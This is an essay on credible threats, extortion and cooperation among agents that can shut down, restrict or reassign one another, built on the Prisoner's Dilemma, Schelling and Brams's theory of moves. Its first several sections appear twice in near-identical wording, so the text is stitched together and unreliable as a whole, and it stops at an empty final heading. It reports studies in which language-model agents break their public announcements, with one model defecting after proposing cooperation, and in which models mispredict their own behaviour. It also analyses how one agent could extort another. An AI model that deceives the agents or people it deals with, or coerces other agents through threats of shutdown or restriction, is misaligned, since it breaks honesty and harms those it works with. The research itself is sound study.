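# Credible threats and mutual gains among learning agents that can shut down, restrict or reassign one another

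## The Prisoner's Dilemma, threats, and the power to constrain another agent

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. In game theory, a threat is a declared response to another player's choice that would harm that player if the threatener carried it out. People mostly use threats to gain at another's expense, but a threat can also leave both sides better off. The threatener loses little as long as the other player complies, and the threat may help both players avoid an outcome they dislike. The economist Thomas Schelling developed much of the theory in the 1950s, using strikes, price wars and nuclear deterrence as examples.

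A software agent can also make threats if it has the power to shut another agent down, restrict its access or reassign its work. Clifton (2020), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, expects advanced AI systems to change how well agents can make credible commitments and model each other, and lists extortion as one of the failures worth preventing. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) points out that an arrangement that lets agents bind themselves to cooperate may also let them make believable threats. For example, ransomware works better for a hacker who can commit to restoring the victim's data after payment.

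### Two agents and a shared service

A game consists of players, the strategies available to each, and a payoff for each player at every combination of strategies. A payoff is a number that represents how good an outcome is for that player, whether or not money is involved.

Two agents, A and B, share a service, such as a database that slows down when either floods it with requests. Each can cooperate by keeping to its share or defect by taking more, and each chooses without seeing the other's choice. A's payoff comes first in each cell.

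| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. So A does better to defect whatever B does, and since the table is symmetric, so does B. Both defect and get 1 each, although they would have gotten 3 each by cooperating. Game theorists call a two-player game a Prisoner's Dilemma if defecting is best for each player whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect.

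Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing its own strategy alone. If both agents cooperate (3, 3), either gains 2 by switching to defection. If only one cooperates (0, 5), the cooperator gains 1 by switching. If both defect (1, 1), an agent that switches alone drops to 0.

Clifton calls the gain from defecting on a cooperator "greed" (here 5 − 3 = 2) and the loss from cooperating with a defector "fear" (here 1 − 0 = 1). Other well-known dilemmas have only one of these temptations. The Stag Hunt, for example, has fear but no greed, so an agent that feels sure its partner will cooperate will do the same. Reassurance does not help in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because an agent has the most to gain by defecting when it is certain the other will cooperate. Taking turns exploiting each other would also be worse than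 mutual cooperation, since each agent would average 2.5 a round instead of 3.

All this holds for a single round. In repeated play an agent can answer today's defection tomorrow, and the calculation changes.

Now add a second stage. Once both choices are visible, either agent may restrict the other, for instance by cutting its request quota. Restricting costs 1 to the agent that does it and takes 4 from the other. The payoffs when A restricts B, and B does nothing in return, are these:

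| First stage | No restriction | A restricts B |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3, 3 | 2, −1 |
| A cooperates, B defects | 0, 5 | −1, 1 |
| A defects, B cooperates | 5, 0 | 4, −4 |
| Both defect | 1, 1 | 0, −3 |

Suppose each agent plans to cooperate and declares that it will restrict the other if the other defects. A lone defector would then get 5 − 4 = 1, less than the 3 it gets by cooperating. If both agents believe the declarations, mutual cooperation is a Nash equilibrium, and neither has to restrict the other.

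As the second row of the table shows, restricting B after it has defected lowers A's payoff from 0 to −1 and does not undo the damage. If A cared only about this round, it would not restrict B, and a B that knew this would defect. The plan is a Nash equilibrium but is not subgame perfect, a stricter condition that requires each player's plan to be a best response from every point the game could reach.

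### Better off than what?

A Pareto improvement makes at least one player better off and none worse off. Moving from payoffs of 1, 1 to 3, 3 is a Pareto improvement, but moving from 3, 3 to 5, 0 is not, because the second player ends up worse off. The definition always needs a baseline, and threats make it easy to use the wrong one.

Suppose that only A has the power to restrict. A defects and declares that it will restrict B unless B cooperates. If B cooperates, A gets 5 and B gets 0 (the threat outcome). If B defects and A carries out the threat, A gets 0 and B gets −3 (the breakdown outcome). B therefore gives in if it believes the threat. Compared with breakdown, the threat outcome is a Pareto improvement, since A gains 5 and B gains 3, but handing one's wallet to a robber is a Pareto improvement in the same sense. Compared with mutual defection, where the two agents end up if neither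 can threaten the other, A gains 4 and B loses 1, which makes the threat extortion.

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) defines its central concept relative to a baseline, as a change to players' default policies that guarantees a Pareto improvement on the default outcome. Claims of mutual gain should take this form, but the definition leaves open what the default should be. If the default already contains a threat, an arrangement that only spares the victim the threatened harm counts as an improvement. For the shared service, the natural baseline is mutual defection, which gives each agent a payoff of 1.

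### Restriction, shutdown and reassignment

Restriction is the mildest of the three constraining acts. It lowers the other agent's payoff for a time, and because the agent that imposed it can lift it, the restricted agent can still gain by changing its behaviour. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, noticed the advantage of harm that builds up and can stop. For example, a landlord removes tenants more easily by shutting off the utilities than by threatening to evict them by force.

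Shutdown ends the relationship, so the agent that orders it loses whatever the remaining rounds would have been worth, less the value of any replacement. With no replacement, it loses 30 if ten rounds of mutual cooperation lay ahead, but only 10 if they would have been rounds of mutual defection. The agent therefore loses the most when the two were cooperating. Shutdown also leaves the other agent unable to comply with any further demand.

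Reassignment moves the other agent's tasks or resources elsewhere, and the agent that orders it may profit. If A gains 2 by taking over some of B's work and loses 1 in making the move, A comes out 1 ahead whatever B did in the first stage. A's threat to reassign the work is therefore credible, but B has reason to doubt that A would hold back if B cooperated.

Designers have long built powers of this kind into agent systems. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) describes classic multi-agent systems in which "norm-enforcer" agents watch the others and can fine or exclude those that break a rule. Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code now has an experimental mode in which one session leads and assigns tasks to the others; the documentation lists shutdown behaviour among the mode's known limitations. This arrangement doesn't require threats, but the lead session does have the power to reassign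 the others.

*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) describes the experiment that most closely matches all three acts. Five language-model agents manage a shared fishery. They choose their catches, discuss rules, write them as short computer programs and vote on them. A rule can penalise excessive catches, move resources between agents or remove an agent from the group. The agents readily drafted laws that would remove members but almost never passed them, even though one version of the fishery could not support all five through harvest alone. Because every rule needs a vote, no agent can threaten removal on its own authority, so the result concerns the group's willingness to exclude members. It does suggest that agents can have a power without being ready to use it.

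### Threats, warnings, promises and force

Schelling (1960), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, uses "threat" narrowly, for a statement that the speaker will do something it would plainly prefer not to do when the time comes. If the speaker would want to do it anyway, he suggests calling the statement a warning. Telling a trespasser that you will shoot is a threat, but telling them that you will call the police is a warning, because most people would call. In the shared service, "I will restrict you if you defect" is a threat, since restricting B lowers A's payoff by 1 and gains A nothing in that round. If restricting a defector also freed capacity worth 2 to A, the same sentence would be a warning, and B would only need to check A's payoffs to see that A would do it.

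Schelling points out that a commitment can change a player's incentives, so that the message that follows is in effect a warning rather than a threat. Suppose A first arranges to incur a penalty of 2 if it lets a defection pass. Restricting B lowers A's payoff by only 1, so A now does better by restricting, and when it tells B about the arrangement it is reporting its real incentives. A threat can be compellent, in which a player threatens to keep to one strategy until the other moves, or deterrent, in which a player threatens to switch strategy if the other moves.

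Schelling argued that a plausible threat need not hurt its target more than its maker, contrary to the game theorists Luce and Raiffa. I think his argument is decisive when the target is rational and believes the threat.

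## The Prisoner's Dilemma, threats, and the power to constrain another agent

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. In game theory, a threat is a declared response to another player's choice that would harm that player if carried out. People mostly use threats to get something at another's expense, but a threat can also leave both sides better off. The threatener loses little as long as the other player complies, and the threat may help both avoid an outcome they dislike. The economist Thomas Schelling developed much of the theory in the 1950s, using cases such as strikes, price wars and nuclear deterrence.

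Software agents can also threaten one another once one has the power to shut another down, restrict its access or reassign its work. Clifton (2020), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, expects advanced AI systems to change how well agents can make credible commitments and model each other, and counts extortion among the failures worth preventing. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) points out that an arrangement that lets agents bind themselves to cooperate may also let them make credible threats. Ransomware, for example, works better for a hacker who can commit to restoring the victim's data after payment.

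### Two agents and a shared service

A game consists of players, the strategies open to each, and a payoff for each player at every combination of strategies. A payoff is a number that represents how good an outcome is for that player, and it need not be an amount of money.

Two agents, A and B, share a database that slows down when either floods it with requests. Each can cooperate by keeping to its share or defect by taking more, and must choose without seeing the other's choice. A's payoff comes first in each cell.

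| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. So A does better to defect whatever B does, and since the table is symmetric, so does B. Both defect and get 1 each, although each would have got 3 if both had cooperated. A two-player game is called a Prisoner's Dilemma when defecting is best for each player whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect.

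Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only outcome in which neither player can gain by changing its own choice alone. If both agents cooperate (3, 3), either one gains 2 by switching to defection. If only one cooperates (0, 5), that agent gains 1 by switching. If both defect (1, 1), an agent that switches alone drops to 0.

Clifton calls the two temptations to defect "greed" and "fear". Greed is the gain from defecting on a cooperator (here 5 − 3 = 2), and fear is the loss from cooperating with a defector (here 1 − 0 = 1). Some other well-known dilemmas have only one of them. The Stag Hunt has fear but no greed, so an agent that is sure its partner will cooperate will cooperate too. Reassurance does not help in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because an agent that is certain of the other's cooperation still gains by defecting. Taking turns exploiting each other would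 give each agent an average of 2.5 a round, less than the 3 each gets from mutual cooperation.

All this holds for a single round. In repeated play an agent can answer today's defection tomorrow, and the calculation changes.

Now add a second stage. Once both choices are visible, either agent may restrict the other, for instance by cutting its request quota. Restricting costs 1 to the agent that does it and takes 4 from the other. The payoffs when A restricts B, and B does nothing in return, are these:

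| First stage | No restriction | A restricts B |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3, 3 | 2, −1 |
| A cooperates, B defects | 0, 5 | −1, 1 |
| A defects, B cooperates | 5, 0 | 4, −4 |
| Both defect | 1, 1 | 0, −3 |

Suppose each agent plans to cooperate and declares that it will restrict the other if the other defects. A lone defector would then get 5 − 4 = 1, less than the 3 it gets by cooperating. If both agents believe the declarations, mutual cooperation is a Nash equilibrium, and neither has to restrict the other.

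The plan's weakness is in the second row of the table. Once B has defected, restricting it lowers A's payoff from 0 to −1 and doesn't undo the harm. If A cared only about this round, it would not restrict B, and if B knew this, it would defect. The plan is a Nash equilibrium but is not subgame perfect, a stricter condition that requires each player's plan to be a best response from every point the game could reach.

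### Better off than what?

A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one player better off and none worse off. Moving from payoffs of 1, 1 to 3, 3 is a Pareto improvement, but moving from 3, 3 to 5, 0 is not, because the second player ends up worse off. The definition always needs a baseline, and threats make it easy to use the wrong one.

Suppose that only A has the power to restrict. A defects and declares that it will restrict B unless B cooperates. B can cooperate and get 0 while A gets 5, or defect, be restricted and get −3. If B believes the threat, it cooperates. Compliance gives the threat outcome, (5, 0), and defiance gives the breakdown outcome, (0, −3). Compared with breakdown, compliance is a Pareto improvement, since A gains 5 and B gains 3, but handing one's wallet to a robber is a Pareto improvement in the same sense. The threat is extortion because A gains 4 and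 B loses 1 compared with mutual defection, where the two agents end up if neither can threaten the other.

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) includes the baseline in its central definition, in which players change their default policies in a way that guarantees a Pareto improvement on the default outcome. This is the right form for such a claim, but it leaves open what the default should be. If the default already contains a threat, an arrangement that only spares the victim the threatened harm will meet the definition. For the shared service, the natural baseline is mutual defection, where each agent receives 1.

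### Restriction, shutdown and reassignment

Restriction is usually the mildest of the three constraining acts. It lowers the other agent's payoff for a time, but the agent that imposed it can end the restriction, so the restricted agent can still gain by changing its behaviour. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling (1956) noted the advantage of harm that builds up gradually. For example, a landlord can remove tenants more easily by shutting off the utilities than by threatening to evict them by force.

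Shutdown ends the relationship, so the agent that orders it loses whatever the remaining rounds would have been worth, less the value of any replacement. This loss is greatest when the two agents were cooperating. With ten rounds left and no replacement, it is 30 if both would have cooperated throughout and 10 if both would have defected. Shutdown also leaves the other agent unable to comply with anything.

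Reassignment moves the other agent's tasks or resources elsewhere, and the agent that orders it may profit. Suppose A can move work worth 2 from B to itself but loses 1 in doing so. A then gains 1 overall, whatever B did in the first stage. A's threat to reassign is therefore credible, but B has reason to doubt that A would hold back if B cooperated.

Powers of this kind are older than language models. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) describes classic multi-agent systems in which "norm-enforcer" agents watch the others and can fine or exclude those that break a rule. Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code now has an experimental mode in which a lead session assigns tasks to the others, though nothing in this arrangement requires threats. The documentation lists shutdown behaviour among the mode's known limitations.

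The closest match to all three acts is an experiment in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), in which five language-model agents manage a shared fishery. They choose their catches, discuss rules, write the rules as short computer programs and vote on them. They can penalise excessive catches, move resources between agents or remove an agent from the group. The agents readily drafted laws that would remove members but almost never passed them, even though one version of the fishery could not support all five through harvest alone. Because the laws need a vote, the result concerns a group's willingness to exclude a member, and an agent that could remove others on its own might act differently.

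### Threats, warnings, promises and force

Schelling (1960), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, uses "threat" narrowly, to mean a statement that one will do something one would plainly prefer not to do when the time comes. If the speaker would want to do it anyway, he suggests calling the statement a warning. Telling a trespasser that one will shoot is a threat, while saying that one will call the police is a warning. In the shared service, "I will restrict you if you defect" is a threat, since A loses 1 by restricting B and gains nothing in that round. If restricting a defector also freed capacity worth 2 to A, the same sentence would be a warning, and B would only need to check A's figures to know whether to believe it.

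In Schelling's account, a commitment can change a player's incentives so that what would have been a threat is in effect a warning. Suppose A first arranges to lose 2 if it lets a defection pass. Restricting B reduces A's payoff by only 1, so A now does better to restrict B, and when it tells B about the arrangement it is reporting its real incentives. Threats can be compellent, where a player threatens to hold to one strategy until the other moves, or deterrent, where it threatens to switch strategy if the other moves.

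A threat can work even if carrying it out would hurt its maker more than its target. The game theorists Luce and Raiffa held that a plausible threat must hurt the target more, but Schelling objected that a target which believes the threat compares only its own payoffs. B compares 3 with 1, and would do the same if A lost 10 instead of 1 by restricting it. A's losses matter to B only as evidence about whether A will act. They also matter to A if B might defy the threat by mistake, because A may then incur them.

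A promise is a declared response that would benefit the other player. Schelling illustrated it with a game that has the structure of a Prisoner's Dilemma, though he did not call it one. He observed that each player can secure the mutual-defection payoff by itself, so neither can threaten the other with anything worse. The two agents can therefore threaten each other only because a second stage gives them the power to restrict. Without that stage, only enforceable promises to cooperate would get them to 3, 3.

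The power to constrain another agent does not make promises unnecessary. If only A can restrict the other agent and B believes A's threat, B will cooperate, and A can then get 3 by cooperating or 5 by defecting. B gains only if A has also promised to cooperate and has some reason to keep its word. Every threat also carries a second promise, often unstated, that compliance will avert the harm. A has no motive to break that promise when the harm is a restriction, which lowers A's payoff by 1, but it does when the harm is a reassignment that A would profit from.

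Without that second promise, a threat is just force. *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of Schelling's 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, distinguishes taking what one wants from making someone give it. Force succeeds through use. The power to hurt works best when held in reserve, and only on a victim that can avoid the harm by complying. The same act can be either, depending on its aim. Jail is force if it is meant to keep criminals off the street, and success then means having more of them inside. If it is meant to discourage crime, it is a threat, and the fewer inside the better. Likewise, an agent that shuts down another to free memory, whatever the other does, is using force rather than making a threat.

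### Agents that learn their behaviour

Schelling remarks in the same chapter that a threat of damage will not work against an unmanned vehicle, because nobody inside it can be frightened. Whether a trained agent resembles the unmanned vehicle or a driver depends on what its training has made it respond to.

A learned agent's behaviour comes from training rather than hand-written rules. A reinforcement-learning policy maps what the agent observes to what it does, and training adjusts it towards actions that earned more reward. A learning pricing algorithm works the same way, with prices as actions and profit as reward. A language model learns to continue text, and developers then train it further to follow instructions and use tools. The first two typically announce nothing, so any threat they make is a regularity in their behaviour that others discover by triggering it. A language model can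 announce what it will do, but the announcement and the later action are separate outputs, which match only as far as training has made them match. For this reason, *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) treats an agent's intention as a decision rule from past play to present action, which an observer infers from the record, and makes no claim about genuine intentions.

*When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows how often agents can act against their own announcements. Groups of five agents played six games over ten rounds. In each round, every agent wrote a private plan, made a public announcement and then acted. Claude Opus 4.6 never broke an announcement in a game that rewards everyone according to the lowest effort in the group, but broke 61.9% of them in a game where everyone loses unless one player makes a sacrifice. Llama-4-Maverick broke between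 10.2% and 98.6% of its announcements, depending on the game. In the games with the most broken announcements, the deviation was already in the private plan more than 90% of the time, though the plan is also generated text and may not reflect how the model reached its choice.

Agents sometimes broke their announcements in ways that helped the group. In a game about splitting a restaurant bill, the Llama agents kept announcing the expensive dish and ordering the cheap one, which left all five better off than they would have been at the equilibrium. Agents in these games could make and break announcements without penalty, so the figures are weak evidence of how the same models would treat a declaration backed by a penalty.

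Agents sometimes confuse cooperation with defection, and an agent that does so could issue a threat with its terms reversed. *From Apology to Action* (2026) reproduces exchanges from a repeated cooperation game. In one, Claude proposes that both sides cooperate, then defects against a partner that cooperated. In another, it describes mutual defection as cooperation. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often such errors occur.

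Asking a model how it would behave is not a reliable way to find out either. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) found a correlation of only +0.04 between models' predictions of their own behaviour and their measured behaviour on nine evaluations. Showing a model the exact test items raised the correlation to +0.24, but asking about "capable AI agents in general" gave a similar +0.28, so the models seem to draw on a general picture of AI assistants. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) found that for several traits, higher self-ratings generally went with less of the behaviour.

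The gap can also appear in the agent that receives a threat. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied a small model, gpt-oss-20b, as it moved through a maze drawn in text. In three illustrative cases, the model correctly reported that a direction was blocked and went that way anyway. Three moves in a toy maze are weak evidence about more complex settings, but an agent might similarly understand that defection will bring a restriction and still defect.

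## Threat power in two-by-two games

Schelling explained threats mostly through cases, whereas the political scientist Steven Brams and his co-author Marek Hessel looked for them in payoff tables. *Threat Power in Sequential Games* (1984) defines threat power as a player's ability to threaten a result that is bad for both players and so obtain one that is better for both. Brams later built the idea into his theory of moves, a variant of game theory in which players start from an existing situation and take turns deciding whether to change it.

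### Counting the games

The theory needs only each player's ranking of the outcomes, from 4 for the best to 1 for the worst, with no ties. For the two agents that share a database, payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 become ranks of 4, 3, 2 and 1:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A defects | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Ranks don't show how much a player stands to gain or lose, but they make it possible to list every two-by-two game. There are 78, counting games that differ only in the labels of the players or strategies as one. Brams and Ismail (2018), in *Stabilizing Cooperative Outcomes in Two-Person Games*, set aside the 21 in which a single outcome is best for both players and call the other 57 conflict games.

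Brams and Ismail call an outcome cooperative if each player ranks it 3 or 4. In 19 of the conflict games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma, a cooperative outcome is not a Nash equilibrium. In 16 of these, players who start at the cooperative outcome will stay there if they think through the moves that would follow. In the other three, foresight does not keep them there, so Brams and Ismail turn to threats. They give the number of conflict games with a cooperative outcome as 44 in one place and 45 in another (the list behind the lower figure omits game 52), but this does not affect the 19.

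### Compellent and deterrent threats

In a compellent threat, a player threatens to hold to one strategy whatever the other player does. This can work if the same outcome is best for both players among those the strategy allows. In a deterrent threat, a player threatens to switch strategy unless the other player complies. This can work if both players would be better off with the outcome of compliance than with the outcome of the switch.

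Brams and Ismail's game 49 illustrates the compellent kind. Row's payoff comes first.

| Game 49 | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 3, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Bottom | 4, 1 | 2, 4 |

Row does better playing bottom whatever Column does. Column can see this and chooses right, which leads to (2, 4), the only Nash equilibrium. Now suppose Row threatens to stick to top. Column would get 3 from left and 2 from right, so it chooses left if it believes the threat. The threat outcome is (3, 3) and the breakdown outcome is (1, 2).

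In game 22 Row needs a deterrent threat.

| Game 22 | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| Bottom | 4, 1 | 1, 2 |

Here Column does better by choosing right whatever Row does, and Row's best reply is top, so the equilibrium is again (2, 4). Committing to one strategy does not help Row, because Column would still choose right. But Row can offer to play top if Column chooses left and threaten to play bottom if it does not. The bottom row holds Column's two worst outcomes, (4, 1) and (1, 2). Column can get at most 2 there, so it prefers to comply and get 3. (The paper's text has (4, 2) instead of (4, 1), but its figure has (4, 1), as strict ranking requires.)

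In both games, Column would have got 4 if Row couldn't have made a threat. Both players do better at (3, 3) than at breakdown, but Row gains and Column loses compared with the equilibrium. The same is true of game 56, the third game in which Brams and Ismail need a threat. By the baseline used for the shared database, all three threats are extortion, even though they lead to the more equal outcome.

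Threat power can also destroy cooperation. In Chicken, two drivers, Row and Column, head straight at each other. Both get 3 if both swerve and 1 if neither does. If only one swerves, that driver gets 2 and the other gets 4. If Row threatens never to swerve, Column can get 2 by swerving or 1 by not swerving, so Column swerves and Row gets 4. Column could make the same threat, and if both carried it out, they would crash.

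The definitions therefore give a prediction only if one player has threat power and the other lacks it. In game 49, for instance, Column could hold to the right, leaving Row with 1 or 2, and get its own best outcome. Brams and Ismail treat threat power as an asymmetry in the players' capabilities, which the payoff table does not show. John Nash, by contrast, used numerical payoffs to measure threat strength, meaning how well each side's threat serves it.

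### Looking ahead in the Prisoner's Dilemma

In the theory of moves, play starts at one of the four outcomes. Either player may switch its strategy, the other may respond, and they alternate until one of them chooses to stop on its turn. They receive payoffs only from the final outcome. A player will not make a first move that leaves it worse off or that brings play back to where it began. Brams calls the outcome that farsighted players reach from a given start a nonmyopic equilibrium.

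Players find it by backward induction, working from the last possible move to the first. Suppose A and B are both cooperating and A considers defecting. If neither ever stopped, A would defect, B would defect, A would return to cooperation and B would do the same, which brings them back to the start. In reverse order, they reason as follows:

- At (1, 4), B has its best outcome and would stop.
- At (2, 2), A would get only 1 by moving on, so it would stop.
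- At (4, 1), B would defect, because it gets 2 at the next outcome and only 1 by staying.
- At (3, 3), A can therefore expect defection to end at (2, 2), so it keeps cooperating.

The game is symmetric, so B keeps cooperating too. In effect each agent holds back because the other would answer a defection in kind.

From other starting points, the same method ends in mutual defection, so under these rules foresight can sustain cooperation only if both agents are already cooperating. If both are defecting, neither moves, because whichever cooperates first would get its worst outcome while the other would get its best and stop there. If only A is defecting, at (4, 1), B defects too and play ends at (2, 2).

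Brams adds a "two-sidedness convention" to reach cooperation from (4, 1). If B could improve its position by moving, but A could produce a better outcome for both than B's move would, A moves first. A knows that it cannot keep its 4, so it returns to cooperation, B lets it, and both get 3.

Woerdman (2000), in *Rationality and Stability in the Theory of Moves*, objects that the convention brings in collective rationality and ignores the conflict between individual and collective interest that makes the game a dilemma. This seems a little too strong, since A does have a selfish reason to return to cooperation if B is about to defect. Timing is a harder problem, because B has to wait for A. In the shared database, A gets 5 a round and B gets 0 while B waits, which gives A a reason to delay. The theory avoids this problem by assuming that players receive nothing until they stop.

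Even with the convention, two agents that start at mutual defection stay there. Suzuki and Muto (2000), in *Farsighted Stability in Prisoner's Dilemma*, modelled foresight with two different stability concepts and found that both allow mutual defection as well as mutual cooperation when the players act independently. Brams and Ismail (2021), in *Every Normal-Form Game Has a Pareto-Optimal Nonmyopic Equilibrium*, later proved that every finite game with strict preferences has at least one nonmyopic equilibrium that is Pareto-optimal. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation at (3, 3) is such an equilibrium, but the theorem does not imply that players who start at mutual defection, (2, 2), will reach it.

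### A threat in the Prisoner's Dilemma

A compellent threat will not get the agents to (3, 3), because B does better by defecting whether A holds to cooperation (4 rather than 3) or to defection (2 rather than 1).

A deterrent threat can bring about mutual cooperation. A offers to cooperate if B does, and threatens to defect if B defects. B then gets 3 by cooperating and 2 by defecting, so it cooperates. If the threat fails, both agents defect, as they would have without it, so unlike in games 22 and 49 they end up no worse off. If it works, both do better than they would have without it.

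A's declaration combines a threat to defect if B defects with a promise to cooperate if B cooperates. B has no reason to doubt the threat, which Schelling would call a warning, because A does better by defecting anyway. The promise is less credible, because once B has cooperated, A would get 5 instead of 3 by breaking it.

A cannot make its choice depend on B's if they choose at the same time, as in the shared database. If A waits to see what B does, B has to cooperate first and then rely on A not to take the 5. Repeated play reduces this risk because B can respond in the next round.

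### Would the threatener go through with it?

Brams and Ismail call a threat credible if the threatened player believes the threatener will carry it out. They assume that the threatener communicates the threat, and they note that its use does not depend on backward induction. Their analysis thus assumes that the threatened player believes the threat, whereas in a stricter sense a threat is credible only if the threatener would in fact carry it out.

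Comparing the threatener's own ranks after defiance and after compliance shows whether a threat meets the stricter sense. The table makes this comparison for the threats discussed so far and for the restriction of B in the shared database. In the database case, A is assumed to cooperate, and its only choice is whether to restrict B.

| Threat | Defied: carry it out or let it pass | Obeyed: keep the promise or break it |
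|---|---|---|
| Game 49: hold to the top | 1 or 2 | 3 or 4 |
| Game 22: switch to the bottom | 1 or 2 | 3 or 4 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma: defect against a defector | 2 or 1 | 3 or 4 |
| Shared database: restrict a defector | 1 or 2 | 4 or 3 |

In games 49 and 22, Row would rather leave defiance unpunished and exploit compliance. In game 49, an irrevocable commitment to the top row solves both problems, because Row can then neither back down nor cheat. In game 22, Row would have to commit to a rule that depends on what Column does.

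Restricting B leaves A worse off, so A's promise not to restrict B is believable and its threat to do so is doubtful. The reverse is true in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because each player gains by defecting.

Brams has acknowledged the need for commitment. In *Optimal Deterrence*, he and Kilgour ask why a country would answer a nuclear attack with a strike that ensures its own destruction. The philosopher David Gauthier had argued that deterrence does not require countries to commit themselves in advance. Brams and Kilgour reply that his reasoning is sensible only if earlier commitments make retaliation certain.

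If players can bind themselves to rules of this kind, cooperation becomes possible but not assured. Bastianello and Ismail (2021), in *Conditional strategy equilibrium*, let each player choose a rule that maps the other's action to its own. They show that in two-player games such rules can support any outcome that gives both players at least what each could guarantee itself. In the Prisoner's Dilemma that includes (3, 3). In game 22 it includes both (3, 3) and (2, 4), so the power to make commitments does not determine whether Row or Column gets the one it prefers.

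Some threats need no commitment at all. Brams and Ismail model the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran as a game in which Iran decides whether to develop weapons and Israel decides whether to attack Iran's nuclear facilities:

| | Israel does not attack | Israel attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Iran does not develop weapons | 3, 4 | 1, 2 |
| Iran develops weapons | 4, 1 | 2, 3 |

If Iran develops weapons, Israel prefers attacking (a payoff of 3) to not attacking (1). If Iran does not, Israel prefers not attacking (4) to attacking (2). These payoffs alone make both Israel's threat to attack and its promise not to attack believable. If Israel can see what Iran has done, Iran gets 3 by not developing weapons and 2 by developing them.

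### What the rules of movement add

The theory of moves can make a threat look credible even when carrying it out hurts the threatener. The shared database shows how. In the original payoffs, with A cooperating throughout, the four possible situations are these:

| | A does not restrict B | A restricts B |
|---|---|---|
| B cooperates | 3, 3 | 2, −1 |
| B defects | 0, 5 | −1, 1 |

A's payoff comes first. When the payoffs are ranked, this is game 35 on Brams and Ismail's list with the players' roles swapped. It is one of the 16 games in which foresight preserves cooperation.

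Suppose B is cooperating without restriction and considers defecting. If B defected, A could restrict it, B could return to cooperation, and A could then lift the restriction. A would lift it because that would raise A's payoff from 2 to 3. Knowing this, a restricted B would return to cooperation and end up with 3 instead of 1. A would expect this and restrict a defecting B, to end up with 3 instead of 0. Defecting would only bring B back to where it started, so B does not defect.

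The single-round analysis gave the opposite answer because play ended with the restriction. In the theory of moves, play can continue after the restriction, so A's payoff of −1 counts only if play stops there.

However, this result depends on where play begins. If B is already defecting, A does not restrict it. The sequence of moves is the same, but play now ends when it returns to B's unrestricted defection. If A lifted the restriction, B would defect again and play would end with A getting 0, so A would do better to keep the restriction and get 2. B can foresee this and would keep defecting while restricted, which gives it 1 instead of −1. Restricting B would therefore leave A with −1, which is worse than the 0 it already has.

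So A faces the same situation and payoffs in both cases, with B defecting and unrestricted, but restricts B in only one. This difference comes only from the rule that ends play when it returns to its starting point. The textbook chapter *Theory of Moves* introduces a rule of this kind as provisional and offers an alternative that permits endless cycling in 36 of the 78 games. The restriction game is one of the 36, so B could defect, be restricted, comply, be released and defect again indefinitely.

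Under the alternative rule, the outcome depends on which player can force the other to stop first. If A can outlast B, B has to stop either at mutual cooperation (3 for B) or at defection under restriction (1 for B), and it chooses cooperation. If B can outlast A, A has to stop either while B defects freely (0 for A) or while A restricts a cooperating B (2 for A). A chooses to keep the restriction, which is B's worst outcome, so B would do better not to use its ability to outlast A.

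Another assumption is that players can undo their moves. Restrictions fit this assumption fairly well, but shutdown does not, because an agent that has been shut down cannot make the next move. Brams and Ismail acknowledge a similar problem when they use Chicken to model a nuclear confrontation, where moving to the mutually worst outcome would probably end the game.

The theory also leaves out any payoffs that players receive before the final outcome. The textbook chapter defends this for politics, where the reward comes from winning rather than from campaigning. The defence does not apply to two agents that share a database for many rounds, because both lose something for as long as a restriction lasts.

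These assumptions bear on an older dispute about whether the theory adds anything to ordinary game theory. Stone (2001), in *The Use and Abuse of Game Theory in International Relations*, argued that it is fundamentally flawed. He reanalysed several articles that used it and concluded that models from ordinary game theory could fit the articles' accounts better. Brams (2001), in *Response to Randall Stone*, answered that Stone had misunderstood both the theory and how to apply and test scientific theories. He also argued that the theory is well suited to path dependence, including cases where people's choices leave them worse off at first.

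Stone's argument about the status of the results is the stronger one. Brams and Ismail themselves note that their backward induction amounts to solving a game tree, the standard diagram for games in which players move in turn. Their results are therefore ordinary results about a different game, in which players take turns, can reverse their moves and receive payoffs only at the end. Whether they apply to a given conflict depends on whether it has these features.

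The Iran example also supports Stone. If Iran chooses first and Israel responds, ordinary backward induction over two moves is enough to reach the agreement. Brams and Ismail grant that economic sanctions were a significant reason for Iran to settle, but their game leaves sanctions out. Brams's point about path dependence still has some merit, because agents that begin by cooperating may have reasons to keep cooperating that don't apply to agents already defecting.

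### Ruling out harm instead of threatening it

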